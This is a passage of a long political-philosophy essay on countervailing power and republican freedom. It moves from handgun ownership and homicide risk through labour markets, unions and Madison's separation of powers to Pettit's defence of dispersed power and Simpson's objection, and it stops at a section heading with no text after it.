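*California adults who live with a gun owner face twice the risk* (Los Angeles Times, 2022) cites a Harvard survey's estimate that American homes held 113 million handguns in 2015, up from 65 million in the mid-1990s. Most buyers want them for protection. If a handgun makes its owner's household safer, the people who live with the owner should be less likely to die by homicide than similar people in homes without guns.

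David Studdert of Stanford University and his colleagues tested this in *Homicide Deaths Among Adult Cohabitants of Handgun Owners in California* (2022). They followed 17,569,096 registered voters aged 21 or over from October 2004 to the end of 2016. None owned a handgun, but 595,448 of them, two thirds of whom were women, began living with a lawful owner during those years. Either someone in their household bought a handgun or they started sharing a home with an owner (Stanford Law School, *Californians Living With Handgun Owners More Than Twice As Likely To Die*).

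During the study 737,012 people died, 2,293 of them by homicide. The results are hazard ratios, which compare the death rates of two groups after adjusting for measured differences between them. A ratio of 2 means that one group died at twice the rate of the other.

| Cause of death | Hazard ratio for people living with handgun owners | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any homicide | 2.33 | 1.78 to 3.05 |
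| Homicide with a firearm | 2.83 | 2.05 to 3.91 |
| Shooting at home by a spouse or intimate partner | 7.16 | 4.04 to 12.69 |

Women made up 84% of the victims of these partner shootings. The first row matters most for the claim about protection, because it covers killings by strangers as well as by relatives. If handguns saved some people from intruders, the figure of 2.33 already accounts for them.

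The absolute risk was small. The whole cohort had about 13 homicide deaths per 100,000 people over up to twelve years. If that had been the risk in homes without handguns, a hazard ratio of 2.33 would imply a risk of about 30 per 100,000 in homes with them. Most people who live with a handgun owner will never be shot, even if the gun makes their home more dangerous.

The study also can't establish how much of the difference the guns caused. People may buy a handgun because they already fear an attack, and a violent man may be more likely than others to own one. The Freeman Spogli Institute, in *Californians Living with Handgun Owners Twice as Likely to Die by Homicide*, notes that the researchers compared people with near neighbours in gun-free homes, which should remove some differences between neighbourhoods but not those between two marriages on the same street. However, some people whom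 the researchers counted as living without handguns may have had one in the house, which would tend to make the measured difference too small.

The results also leave out some of the people whom a household gun might protect or endanger. The researchers didn't follow the handgun owners themselves, and Studdert told the Los Angeles Times that they hadn't counted the deaths of children. A count of homicides also can't show how often someone used a gun to scare off an intruder. David Hemenway, who directs Harvard's centre for research on injuries, told Medical Xpress (2022) that the study shows that a gun in the home is bad for the people who live there. That claim is a little stronger than an observational study can prove, but the results are hard to reconcile with the belief that handguns make households much safer.

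Suicide adds to the risk. Miller, Zhang and colleagues, in *Suicide deaths among women in California living with handgun owners*, followed 9.5 million women who lived in homes without handguns at the start. When someone they lived with acquired one, their suicide rate rose substantially compared with that of women whose households never did, and firearm suicides accounted for the whole increase. These deaths count against buying a gun to keep a household safe, but they are not evidence of domination, because suicide isn't interference by another person.

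### Risk and domination

Homicide figures cannot measure domination directly. A wife may give in to her husband in every argument because he keeps a pistol in the bedroom, but if he never fires it, she will appear in the data as a survivor. A couple might also face a high risk of being killed by a burglar without either dominating the other. A republican would also want to know whether an owner has used the gun to threaten anyone, whether the people he lives with could afford to leave, and whether the police would come if they called.

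The California results concern unequal power, so they bear less on mutual domination than on the older, one-sided kind. Schmidt imagined people with equal weapons and equal skill, but Studdert's team studied people who had no handgun and lived with someone who did. A violent husband with a pistol may dominate an unarmed wife, however the dispute between Schmidt and MacRae is settled.

If a man who abuses his partner has a gun, giving her one too would make them more equal, but he could still shoot first, and she would have to guard against someone who sleeps in the same house. A court order that takes away his guns reduces his power without requiring her to threaten him. In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), the US Supreme Court upheld a federal law that bars people from having guns while they are under certain domestic-violence restraining orders. Such a law protects her only if a judge grants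 the order and someone collects the guns.

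## Competing employers and trade unions

Workers and employers can punish each other by refusing to deal. A worker can leave for another job or join her colleagues in stopping work. An employer who expects either response cannot treat her badly with complete impunity. Because these punishments are not violent, the labour market is a more favourable case for countervailing power than gun ownership.

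### Galbraith and Stigler

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith coined the term "countervailing power" in *American Capitalism* (1952). Economists had usually relied on competition to restrain powerful firms. A manufacturer who charged too much would lose customers to another, and an employer who paid too little would lose staff to other employers. Galbraith thought this restraint had largely gone from industries where a few large companies avoided undercutting each other. He argued that pressure now came from the companies' customers and suppliers, who organised against them.

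Galbraith argued that economic power creates the power that opposes it ("the first begets the second"). People who deal with a dominant company need protection from it, and they stand to gain a share of its high profits if they organise. His clearest example was steel, where he held that the companies' own power had brought the workers' union into being. Around 1900, a customer who thought a mill charged too much could buy elsewhere or do without steel, but a worker usually couldn't move and had to have a job. In the early 1920s, steelworkers still had a seventy-two-hour week, with a twenty-four-hour shift every fortnight.

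The timing doesn't fit this account very well, because steelworkers had needed a union for decades before they got one. The steel companies defeated a national strike in 1919. US Steel, the largest of them, gave up the twelve-hour day in 1923 under pressure from the public and President Harding, while refusing to bargain with any union. It signed a contract with the new steelworkers' union only in 1937, two years after Congress passed the National Labor Relations Act. As Domhoff explains in *The Rise and Fall of Labor Unions In The U.S.*, the Act was supposed to put the government's power behind workers' right to organise.

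Galbraith knew that a shared need doesn't always produce an organisation. *The Counterfeit Concept of Countervailing Power* (Vance, 1954), a hostile Marxist review, quotes Galbraith's explanation of why farmers' selling cooperatives had limited success. A cooperative could raise prices only by holding crops back, but it couldn't control how much its members grew. Farmers who didn't join got the higher price without holding anything back. Galbraith accepted that his theory justified government support for groups in this position.

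George Stigler, another economist, raised a different objection at a meeting of the American Economic Association in 1953. He said Galbraith had never explained why two powerful parties should "eliminate, and not merely redistribute, monopoly gains". Suppose a company makes radios for 60 each and sells them to shops for 100, and the shops charge 110. A large chain then negotiates the company's price down to 80. If the chain still charges 110, its customers gain nothing, and the two firms have only divided the profit differently.

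Galbraith conceded much of this at the same meeting. He said his critics were probably right that large chains passed their savings on because retailing was still competitive, and that he had been reluctant to admit he was relying on competition. Later research mostly supports Stigler. Snyder (2008), in *Countervailing Power*, describes studies of medicines and hospital services which found that large buyers got discounts only where suppliers competed. Alexander (2020), in a paper of the same name, cites evidence that American health insurers have used their size to pay hospitals less while patients' premiums went up. She wrote it for the American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for strong competition law.

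Unions and employers can also settle at someone else's expense. Galbraith himself wrote that when demand is strong, they have no real conflict, because they can agree on higher wages and pass the cost on in higher prices. He thought peace in the coalfields was well worth more expensive coal. That may be right, but it defends unions on behalf of workers and does nothing for consumers. Republicans can accept it up to a point, since a higher price doesn't by itself put anyone at another's mercy. They have more reason to worry when customers cannot buy elsewhere.

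### Taylor on the freedom to leave

Galbraith largely assumed that workers could not easily change employers. The political theorist Robert Taylor argues that the state should make it easier for them. In *Market Freedom as Antipower* (2013), he claims that republicans should want competitive markets for the same reason they want the rule of law, because both protect people from arbitrary interference.

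Taylor's worst case is a town with a single employer, which economists call a monopsony. Butte, Montana, came close when the Anaconda Copper Mining Company dominated its labour market. Such a company can keep wages down by hiring fewer people. If it employs ten workers at 900 a week and has to raise everyone's pay to 920 to attract an eleventh, hiring her costs 1,120 a week, which is her own 920 plus 20 for each of the other ten. If her work brings in 1,000, the company won't hire her. Its workers have nowhere else to go, so its managers can deny them breaks, ignore their safety or demand sex from them. If the company pays more than it needs to, he calls this a kind of discretionary charity, which leaves the workers in much the same position as a slave with a kind master.

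In a perfectly competitive market there are many employers, and workers lose nothing by leaving. A company that underpays or bullies its workers loses them to its rivals. Taylor argues that the company cannot interfere with its workers at will, because supply and demand set the wage, or with impunity, because its profits fall if it tries. Its managers still give orders, but Taylor compares a worker who accepts this to a diner who lets a sushi chef choose her meal. The chef's discretion is not arbitrary if the diner expects to enjoy the meal, the chef keeps within limits they both understand, and she could have eaten somewhere else.

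Most people depend on their jobs far more than on any restaurant, so the comparison makes a job look easier to leave than it usually is. But Taylor treats perfect competition as an ideal that real markets only approach, and he thinks the state should bring them closer to it by breaking up employers' cartels, forbidding wage discrimination, telling workers about their rights and about vacancies, and helping them pay to move. He also suggests grants of capital and an unconditional basic income, which would let people leave the labour market altogether. He accepts that employers may keep a good deal of power without such measures.

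### How much an employer can take

Suppose a woman's job pays 1,000 a week, the next best job pays 980, and moving to it would cost her the equivalent of 10 a week. She would have 970 a week if she left, so her employer can impose a loss of up to 30 a week before she is better off leaving. The loss might be lower pay, unpaid overtime, or rudeness that she would pay up to 30 a week to avoid.

| Situation | Next best weekly income | Weekly cost of moving | Most the employer can take |
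|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 980 | 10 | 30 |
| The state pays for the move | 980 | 0 | 20 |
| Another employer raises its offer | 995 | 10 | 15 |
| Other employers collude on wages | 850 | 10 | 160 |
| No other job, basic income of 400 | 400 | 0 | 600 |

A worker can do little on her own about collusion between employers, and she may not know about it. In 2010, the US Department of Justice made six technology companies, including Apple and Google, give up agreements not to approach each other's staff. The companies' engineers were well paid and mobile, but they still needed a public investigator to protect their chances of a better offer.

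The limit of 30 also assumes that she can choose when to leave. Suppose she would otherwise stay for 100 weeks, so that moving costs her 1,000 in total. If she finds the other job before resigning, she loses 3,000 over that period. If her employer dismisses her without notice and she takes ten weeks to find the same job, she loses 12,800. An employer who tells her to sign a false safety report or leave today can therefore put far more pressure on her than the table suggests. Unemployment benefit of 500 a week would reduce her loss to 7,800, and ten weeks' notice at full pay would reduce it to 2,800.

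This is a problem for Taylor, who wants employers to be free to dismiss people at will. He takes much of his model from the Nordic countries, which combine flexible hiring and firing with generous welfare benefits, and he warns that adopting only some of his policies could increase domination. Even with all of them in place, leaving a job cannot undo an injury. A worker assaulted by her supervisor can resign the next day, but she needs a court to punish him.

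There is good evidence that the freedom to leave helps workers. *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets* (2016), by Suresh Naidu, Yaw Nyarko and Shing-Yi Wang, studies a reform in the United Arab Emirates. Before 2011, migrant workers whose contracts had expired generally needed their employer's permission to take another job in the country. The government then dropped this requirement. The paper uses payroll records to compare workers whose contracts expired before and after the change, and finds that the reform raised earnings by roughly 10%. More workers also stayed with their employers, because fewer left the country. This supports Taylor's prediction that employers will often improve pay before anyone has to leave. But employers also recruited fewer new migrants and paid them less.

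### What a union adds

One resignation hardly hurts a large company. Suppose 200 people work on the same terms, and each contributes 1,200 a week towards wages, other costs and profit. If the company cuts everyone's pay by 30 a week, it gains 6,000 a week. If they all strike, it loses 40,000 a week, even after saving their wages. A four-week strike would therefore cost it 160,000, or about 27 weeks of gains from the pay cut, so the threat of a strike may well deter the company from cutting pay.

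A strike would also cost each worker 4,000 in wages over the four weeks, which would take more than two and a half years to recover at 30 a week. The workers would do better if the company believed the threat and they never had to strike.

In the short run, both sides could accept any wage between 970 and 1,200, so the outcome depends largely on who can hold out longer. Taylor objects that reciprocal power reduces arbitrary interference without eliminating it, as Pettit also holds, and that a union can itself dominate employers who have to compete for staff. His example is American schools, where many districts compete for teachers whose unions organise across whole states.

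After a 2011 Wisconsin law restricted collective bargaining, school districts could negotiate pay with individual teachers as existing agreements expired. In *Flexible Wages, Bargaining, and the Gender Gap* (2022), Barbara Biasi and Heather Sarsons found that this change widened the pay gap between men and women with the same credentials, except where a woman was the principal or superintendent. Taylor argues that competition between employers should remove such differences. The finding suggests that weakening teachers' unions gave school officials more discretion over women's pay, though it doesn't prove that the unions never abuse their power.

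Taylor accepts that unions may be the best protection where the state cannot make employers compete, and he names hospital nursing as a market in which employers have often colluded. Elena Prager and Matt Schmitt's *Employer Consolidation and Wages* (2021) compares pay in places where US hospitals merged between 2000 and 2010 with pay where they did not. Within four years of the mergers that reduced local competition most, nurses and pharmacy workers earned about 7% less than they otherwise would have, and other skilled staff about 4% less. The study found no clear effect on less skilled staff, such as kitchen workers and cleaners, who could more easily find similar work outside hospitals. The mergers reduced wages less where unions were strong.

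The mergers were not random, so something else about those hospitals might have held wages down. But mergers between hospitals in different areas, which left local competition unchanged, did not have the same effect. This makes employer power the most likely explanation. The results also suggest that unions matter most to people whose training limits them to a few employers.

### The laws behind exit and strikes

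Workers can leave only if the law lets them. In the early twentieth century, Alabama law presumed that a worker who took an advance on his wages and then left had committed fraud. The US Supreme Court struck the law down as a form of forced labour in *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911). A contract that forbids someone to work for a competitor is much milder, but it also makes leaving harder. Workers' ability to leave therefore depends on limits to what employers can put in a contract, as well as on competition law to stop employers colluding.

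Unions need an exemption from competition law, because workers who agree on a price for their labour can resemble a cartel. In 1908, the US Supreme Court held that a hatters' union had broken the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, by organising a boycott. Congress later exempted ordinary union activity. Alexander describes this as a decision to put workers' living standards ahead of competition in the labour market.

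Workers also need protection from dismissal while they organise. An employer who can sack the organisers removes the threat of a strike before anyone can use it, much as A removed the threat of retaliation by stealing B's weapons. Even a right to strike may not be enough if employers can permanently replace strikers. In 1938, the Supreme Court held that they could do so when workers struck over pay, provided that the employer had not broken labour law. If the company in the example could find 200 replacements at once, it would lose almost nothing from a strike.

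Some workers can manage without much legal help. Galbraith observed that skilled craftsmen formed lasting American unions earlier than other workers, even though employers and often the public were hostile. He also noted that even unorganised workers have a strong position when labour is scarce. But people who are hard to replace usually need protection least. Until the law changed, private power was too weak to protect workers such as steelworkers in 1919 or migrants in the Emirates before 2011.

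Employers or unions may gain influence over the officials who enforce the law. *Fighting Power with Power* (2021) argues that a state with too little power is also open to capture, since dominant groups can extend their advantages by private means. Denmark keeps the state's role fairly small. It has no statutory minimum wage, and unions and employers' associations settle most pay between themselves. Taylor dislikes such arrangements because they depend on restraint by both sides. Denmark doesn't rely on restraint alone, though, because a special Labour Court can fine either side for breaking a collective agreement.

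## Madison's separation of powers

Denmark's Labour Court can fine a union or an employer, but the court is part of the state, which must also be restrained. James Madison, who helped draft the US Constitution, wanted public officials to do much of this by restraining one another, so he proposed dividing power among people who could block each other and would want to. His design builds countervailing power into a constitution, and so draws on both of the routes to non-domination that Pettit compared.

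Madison made the argument in *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays that he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay wrote to persuade New York to ratify the Constitution. The four most relevant essays, numbers 46, 47, 48 and 51, appeared within nine days in early 1788. Hamilton and Madison both claimed to have written number 51, but the internal evidence points to Madison.

### Why written limits fail

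Opponents of the Constitution complained that it mixed legislative, executive and judicial powers, which the French writer Montesquieu had said must stay apart. In *The Federalist 47*, Madison agreed about the danger, calling the accumulation of all three powers in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny", even if the people had elected whoever held them. Someone who makes a law, enforces it and judges those accused of breaking it can interfere with them at will, and no other official can punish him.

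Madison thought his opponents had misread Montesquieu, whose model was Britain. The British king could veto laws and appoint judges, and the House of Lords was the highest court. Madison concluded that Montesquieu could only have meant that nobody should hold the whole power of two departments. Several state constitutions demanded a stricter separation, but none achieved it. Maryland's, for example, declared that the three powers should be forever separate but let the legislature choose the governor.

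In *The Federalist 48*, Madison explained why declaring the branches separate in a constitution does not keep them separate. He called such declarations "parchment barriers" and thought legislatures were the most likely to break through them. A legislature's powers are broad and hard to define, so it can hide an encroachment in a complicated bill. It also controls taxation and has great influence over other officials' pay. A governor's powers are narrower, so people would notice more easily if he exceeded them.

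Madison's evidence came from two states. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of Virginia, reported that judges and executive officers there depended on the legislature for their pay, and some for their jobs. He said the legislature decided disputes that belonged in court and got into the habit of directing the executive, and he remarked that 173 despots would surely be as oppressive as one. In Pennsylvania, a council that reviewed officials' conduct in 1783 and 1784 found that the assembly had violated the right to a jury trial, changed judges' salaries that the constitution required to be fixed, and taken over court cases.

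Two states are a small sample, and Jefferson was complaining about an assembly he'd had to work with. Madison also conceded that the war with Britain explained some of the breaches, and that Pennsylvania's executive had often broken the constitution too. The examples still support his main point, because both legislatures crossed written constitutional limits with little resistance.

### Giving officials the means and the motive

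In *The Federalist 51*, Madison proposed giving the members of each department "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others. A veto is one such means. The motive is ambition, since a president who sought power by running for office has reason to stop Congress from taking it. This can work even if officials don't love liberty, as long as their own standing depends on the powers of their office.

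Madison thought the departments of government had to be independent, so he wanted the members of each to have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others or setting their pay. He made an exception for the choice of judges, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent, because they need special qualifications. He also expected that permanent tenure would soon end any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them.

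Madison also thought each department's defences should match the danger it faced, which is a better rule than giving every department the same defences. Because the legislature is the strongest department in a republic, he wanted it split into two houses elected in different ways. The president, who is weaker, gets a veto.

Suppose that a majority in the House of Representatives, angry about a ruling, passes a bill to cut the judges' pay.

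| Who | How they find out | What they can do | Why they would want to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senators | The bill needs their votes | Reject it | They have different electors and longer terms, and may not share the House's anger |
| President | The bill needs his signature | Veto it, unless two thirds of both houses override him | A Congress that controlled the judges could turn on him next |
| Judges | They would lose money | Refuse to apply it, because the Constitution forbids cutting a sitting judge's pay | To protect their income and independence |
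| State governments | From newspapers and their own members of Congress | Protest, and organise opposition with other states | They could lose power if nothing restrained Congress |
| Voters | From any of the others | Elect a different House within two years | They may need an independent judge themselves |

The senators probably have the weakest motive, since they belong to the legislature and may gain from its power over the courts. The judges have the strongest motive, but they depend on others to carry out their decisions.

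Several independent checks are also harder to disable than one. The official in the earlier example holds back as long as her chance of punishment is above one in three. Suppose three bodies each have an independent 30% chance of punishing her. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If she disables one, it is still 51%. She has to disable two before it falls to 30% and the abuse becomes worth attempting.

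Federalism adds a second division of power. The states and the federal government restrain each other, and each has its own internal checks. Madison called this a "double security" for the people's rights. But checks between officials don't help a minority if every official answers to the same hostile majority. Madison thought an authority independent of the people, such as a hereditary king, would be a precarious remedy, because a king might side with the majority or turn against everyone. He relied instead on the size of the country, which would contain so many interests and religious sects that an unjust majority would seldom form.

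### State militias against a federal army

Madison also considered what would happen if the federal government ignored these checks and used force. He expected the states to resist first by refusing to cooperate with federal officers, passing obstructive laws and organising together. He thought it absurd that the people would let their representatives build an army to oppress them, but he still estimated how large such an army could be.

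*The Federalist 46* held that, by the best estimates, no country could keep a standing army larger than one hundredth of its population, or one twenty-fifth of those able to bear arms. For the United States, this meant at most 25,000 to 30,000 soldiers. Madison wrote that they would face a militia of nearly half a million armed citizens, led by officers from their own ranks and by state governments they trusted. The militia would have outnumbered the army by between 17 and 20 to one.

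These figures are reasonably consistent. An army of that size implies a population of 2.5 to 3 million, of whom 625,000 to 750,000 could bear arms. The first census, in 1790, counted about 3.9 million people, including nearly 700,000 enslaved people and about 800,000 free white males aged 16 or over. A militia of half a million would still have outnumbered an army of one hundredth of that population, or 39,000 soldiers, by almost 13 to one. In theory, the country could have raised that many militiamen, though many would have had little training.

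Madison's conclusion depends on regular soldiers being expensive. He noted that European kings made their armies as large as "the public resources will bear". A regular soldier needs food, pay and equipment all year and produces nothing else, while a militiaman supports himself until he has to fight. If soldiers became cheaper, or fewer citizens turned out, the militia's advantage would shrink quickly:

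| Situation | Soldiers | Militiamen who fight | Militiamen per soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madison's figures | 30,000 | 500,000 | 16.7 |
| Soldiers cost a third as much | 90,000 | 500,000 | 5.6 |
| One militiaman in ten turns out | 30,000 | 50,000 | 1.7 |
| Both | 90,000 | 50,000 | 0.6 |

Better weapons and training could have the same effect as cheaper soldiers. If one soldier is a match for two militiamen, the army loses in the first two cases and wins in the others.

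The Union exceeded Madison's limit on the size of armies during the Civil War. By 1865 it had about a million men under arms, between 4% and 5% of the North's population. Today the United States has only about 1.3 million active-duty troops, or 0.4% of its population, but they have aircraft and armoured vehicles that no group of citizens could match.

Madison expected the militia to protect states from the federal government. The organised militia has since become the National Guard, which the federal government largely pays for and the president can call into federal service. In October 2025, President Donald Trump took control of Illinois Guard troops over the governor's objections and tried to deploy them in Chicago. Illinois had to sue to stop the deployment, and in December the Supreme Court refused in *Trump v. Illinois* to let it go ahead while the case continued.

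Milder forms of state resistance have lasted better. The Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that the federal government cannot order state police to carry out its programmes. Several states forbid their officers to help with immigration arrests.

Madison's militia also protected only some people. In the South, militiamen put down slave revolts and helped patrol the roads for runaways. The armed citizens who were supposed to prevent federal domination therefore also upheld slavery, the most complete form of private domination in the country.

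### Loyalty to party

Madison expected ambition to tie officials to their institutions, but within a few years most officials also belonged to parties. In February 1801, the Federalists, who had just lost an election, created sixteen new circuit judgeships, and their president filled them with his supporters. Jefferson's Republicans then took the presidency and both houses of Congress, and Madison became secretary of state. In 1802, the Republicans abolished the new courts. The Senate or the president could have protected the judges, but the Republicans controlled both and wanted the judges gone. Congress also cancelled the Supreme Court's next term, so the justices did not meet until February 1803, and they then let the repeal stand.

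The legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that whether Congress restrains a president depends more on party competition than on rivalry between institutions. When the president's party controls Congress, its members share his aims and usually benefit from his success. According to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, a single party has controlled both Congress and the presidency more often than not since 1832. In the numerical example, if all three bodies follow one party's decision, the official's chance of punishment falls from 66% to 30%, so she would gain from the abuse without having to disable anyone.

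Levinson and Pildes doubted that courts could make up for weak congressional checks on a president whose party controls Congress. Judges usually uphold what a president does if Congress has authorised it or silently accepted it. In 2004, for instance, the Supreme Court held that Congress's authorisation of force after the September 11 attacks was enough to justify military detentions. Levinson and Pildes concluded that strong judicial review may be possible only under divided government, when people need it least. They proposed giving the minority party in Congress the power to issue subpoenas.

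New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* cites the investigations of Watergate and the Iran-Contra affair and the Church Committee's inquiry into the intelligence agencies, all of which took place when the president's opponents controlled Congress. The wider evidence that divided government leads to more investigations is mixed. The political scientist David Mayhew found roughly as many high-profile investigations under unified government as under divided government between 1946 and 1990. Douglas Kriner and Liam Schwartz later used a broader measure and found that divided government produced more.

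Officials have also defied presidents of their own party on important occasions. In 1937, Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress for up to six new Supreme Court justices who might uphold his programmes. The Senate rejected the plan, although Democrats held about three quarters of its seats. In 1952, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Democratic presidents had appointed all nine justices, but six of them ruled that he had no power to do it.

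*Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers* (Elinson, 2023) argues that scholars have underestimated conflicts within parties. These conflicts can also weaken an opposition party. *Party Divisions and Separation of Powers* (2020), a post on the legal blog Balkinization, points out that disagreements among House Democrats delayed the first impeachment inquiry into Trump by many months and narrowed the charges. In a draft of his article, Elinson adds that divided government has not yet produced a sustained defence of Congress's powers.

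Two disputes from Trump's second term make a good test, because Republicans controlled both houses of Congress and Republican presidents had appointed six of the nine justices.

The Constitution gives Congress the power to impose tariffs, but in 2025 Trump put them on most imports by declaring emergencies under a 1977 law that doesn't mention tariffs. Madison's theory predicts that Congress would defend its power to tax. A few Republican senators joined Democrats in voting to end some of the emergencies, but House Republican leaders blocked a vote by declaring that the remaining days of the session would not count toward the deadline for holding one. When the House finally voted in February 2026 to end the tariffs on Canada, only six Republicans supported the measure, and neither house came close to the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto.

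Importers had a stronger motive than Congress did. An Illinois toy company called Learning Resources sued, and on 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the law did not authorise the tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority were Republican appointees, including two chosen by Trump. Trump announced a new global tariff the same day, but under a different law that limits such tariffs to 15% and to 150 days unless Congress extends them.

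The second dispute was about spending, which Congress also controls. In August 2025, Trump asked Congress to cancel billions of dollars of foreign aid it had already approved, so late that the money would expire before Congress had to respond. Susan Collins, the Republican who chaired the Senate's spending committee, said that withholding the money this way was clearly illegal, but Congress did nothing to stop it. A district judge ordered the administration to spend the money. In September the Supreme Court suspended that order for about $4 billion, partly because the law in question probably did not allow the groups challenging the administration to sue. Only the three Democratic appointees recorded a dissent, and the money expired four days later.

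Levinson and Pildes were therefore largely right about Congress in both disputes. They were right about the Court in the spending case, though its order was provisional, and wrong about it in the tariff case. The justices who ruled against the tariffs had permanent tenure, so they did not need their party's support to keep their jobs, whereas most Republicans in Congress would soon face Republican primary voters. This is some evidence for Madison's view that tenure makes officials independent of the people who appointed them, but much weaker evidence that ambition will make legislators defend Congress.

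Judges have also made it harder for Congress to defend itself. Congress could originally end an emergency declared by the president by a vote of both houses, without his signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a similar arrangement in another law, and Congress then changed the emergency law so that the president could veto the vote. A president with the support of 34 senators can now keep an emergency in force. In *The Separation-of-Powers Counterrevolution*, Bowie and Renan (2022) object to judges enforcing limits between the branches that the Constitution doesn't state, such as the ban on vetoes by Congress. Their objection seems strong here, although a weaker Supreme Court might not have stopped the tariffs.

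### Pettit's defence of dispersed power

In *Dispersing Power within the State*, Pettit defends this kind of government, which he calls polycentric, against three objections. He traces it to the Roman republic as the Greek historian Polybius described it in the second century BCE. Rome had two consuls at a time, assemblies that elected them and voted on laws, and tribunes ordinary citizens could appeal to. Polybius thought each part of the state could thwart the others, and the Romans had arrived at this arrangement without planning it, in his view.

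#### Sovereignty

The French lawyer Jean Bodin made the first objection in 1576, four years after a massacre of Protestants brought France close to collapse. He argued that laws are commands and so need a commander. In his view, the commander has to be a single person or assembly, because otherwise the laws might contradict one another. Nothing within the state can stand above this commander. Bodin concluded that a state with divided powers would have no sovereign and would not really be a state.

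Pettit replies with the comparison to Oxford and its colleges, and the tariff dispute illustrates his point. Congress had passed the law, Trump had applied it, and the Supreme Court decided what it meant. Officials disagreed for a year, but by the end there was one answer on whether importers owed the money under that law.

#### Democracy

The second objection is that unelected judges and agencies frustrate the will of the people. Pettit replies that the people have no single will, since different voting rules and electoral districts produce different winners from the same voters. Majority preferences can even be inconsistent. If one voter ranks three policies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever policy wins, a majority prefers another.

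Pettit takes democracy in its older Greek sense, in which ordinary people have considerable power by whatever means. Besides voting in elections, people can challenge the government in court, in the press and on the streets, demand reasons for its decisions, and rely on some officials to watch others. They don't have to do these things constantly, because officials who know that people could object will often restrain themselves. Pettit adds that citizens should be able to change the system itself by initiating referendums that are protected against lobbying.

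*Which republicanism are we talking about?*, an essay on the Oxford politics blog OxPol, sharply criticises Pettit's earlier work on this subject. It describes Madison and his co-authors on *The Federalist* as oligarchs who wanted to protect people from their own supposed errors, and accuses Pettit of adopting their paternalism. The essay asks why republicans don't worry about the power of the smaller group that gets its way when officials block a majority. It also notes that the US Supreme Court tolerated slavery and then racial segregation for more than 150 years, while Britain's more centralised government abolished slavery earlier.

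This is partly true. In *The Federalist 10*, Madison's examples of wicked projects that a majority might pursue included cancelling debts and dividing property equally, so the minorities he had in mind included creditors and landowners. Slaveholders used the Senate and the courts to protect themselves for decades. But Britain's Parliament faced few checks both when it turned against the slave trade and during the century and more when it had supported it. The comparison suggests that checks protect whichever minorities can use them. Pettit says that people need equal access to the means of control, which would rule out the Constitution of 1788, but equal access is hard to achieve when lawsuits and lobbying cost money.

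#### Gridlock

Hobbes thought that divided powers would destroy each other, and Pettit concedes that critics of divided power can point to many problems in the United States. Pettit thinks limits on campaign money, an easier way to amend the constitution and a less political method of appointing judges would help with some of these problems. He blames the others on the country's radical dispersion of power, and prefers a more moderate dispersion like Australia's.

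American voters elect the president and Congress separately. Australian voters elect only a parliament, whose majority chooses the prime minister and must keep supporting him or risk the fall of the government. Australia still has independent courts, an electoral commission, a central bank, an ombudsman and other agencies that elected politicians don't control. Pettit expects this difference to have three effects:

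- Gridlock is rarer, because the government controls the lower house and has a strong interest in compromise when it doesn't control the Senate.
- Lobbyists have to persuade a minister or a whole party, where in Congress a few legislators, or even one, may be enough to defeat a measure.
- Voters are less tribal, because parties can promise a programme and carry it out, which gives people a reason to choose between policies. American parties can offer little more than a brand, which people may support like a sports team.

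Pettit calls these explanations tentative and says they need empirical checking, especially the one about tribal voters. Comparing two countries can't settle the matter, since they differ in many other ways. Australia has compulsory voting, which gives parties less reason to excite their most loyal supporters. Australia has also had serious gridlock. In 1975, the opposition used the Senate to hold up the government's budget, and the governor-general ended the deadlock by dismissing the prime minister.

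The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman had already reached a similar conclusion in *The New Separation of Powers* (2000). He advised other countries against copying the separately elected American president and recommended "constrained parliamentarianism", in which a prime minister governs only with the support of an elected chamber. His evidence came from the practice of countries including Germany, India, Canada and South Africa, and was broader than Pettit's single comparison.

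But moderate dispersion relies on the party discipline that worried Levinson and Pildes. Australian legislators who belong to the governing party have to support the ministers they are supposed to supervise, so more depends on the Senate, the courts and the independent agencies. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government wrongly demanded money from more than 400,000 welfare recipients, using a method that estimated their fortnightly earnings from their annual income. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which is on Pettit's list of independent bodies, found that the method had no legal basis. An appeal would have led to a public ruling, but the government didn't appeal and kept using the method until a test case in the Federal Court forced it to concede.

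## Simpson's objection that a people able to restrain the state can dominate its members

The Australian government gave way when a test case reached the Federal Court, although the government had police and soldiers and the court had neither. If a government defies its judges, someone else has to enforce the constitution against it. Pettit assigns that task to the citizens, who can vote, protest, disobey and, as a last resort, rebel. He therefore relies on the people acting together to protect everyone from the state that protects them from one another.

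Simpson, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that giving citizens the power to restrain the state cannot deliver republican freedom, because citizens who can overpower a government by acting together can also overpower any individual citizen.

### Three equals and a ruler

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each have a strength of 1, and the stronger side always wins. None of them can beat another alone. But if Ben and Cal combine, they have 2 against Ann's 1 and can split her harvest of 12, getting 6 each. Ann could keep Ben from joining Cal by giving him 7, but she would then lose most of her harvest without a fight.

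Now add a ruler with a strength of 2.5 who defends anyone under attack. Ben and Cal would face a combined strength of 3.5 if they attacked Ann, so they leave her alone. If the ruler attacks one of the three, they can stop him together, because their combined strength is 3. Everyone is safe as long as all three unite against the ruler.

This works only because the group is so small. In a society of 1,000 equally strong people, any 251 of them can stop a ruler with a strength of 250. But any 252 can defeat both the ruler and the person he is defending, whose combined strength is 251. To protect one person against all the others, the ruler would need a strength of at least 998, and it would then take at least 999 people to stop him. Real states get their strength from soldiers and officials who may change sides, so the figures are only illustrative. Still, if a realistic uprising could restrain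 a state, that state probably couldn't protect someone from a crowd of about the same size.

### Simpson's masters and villagers

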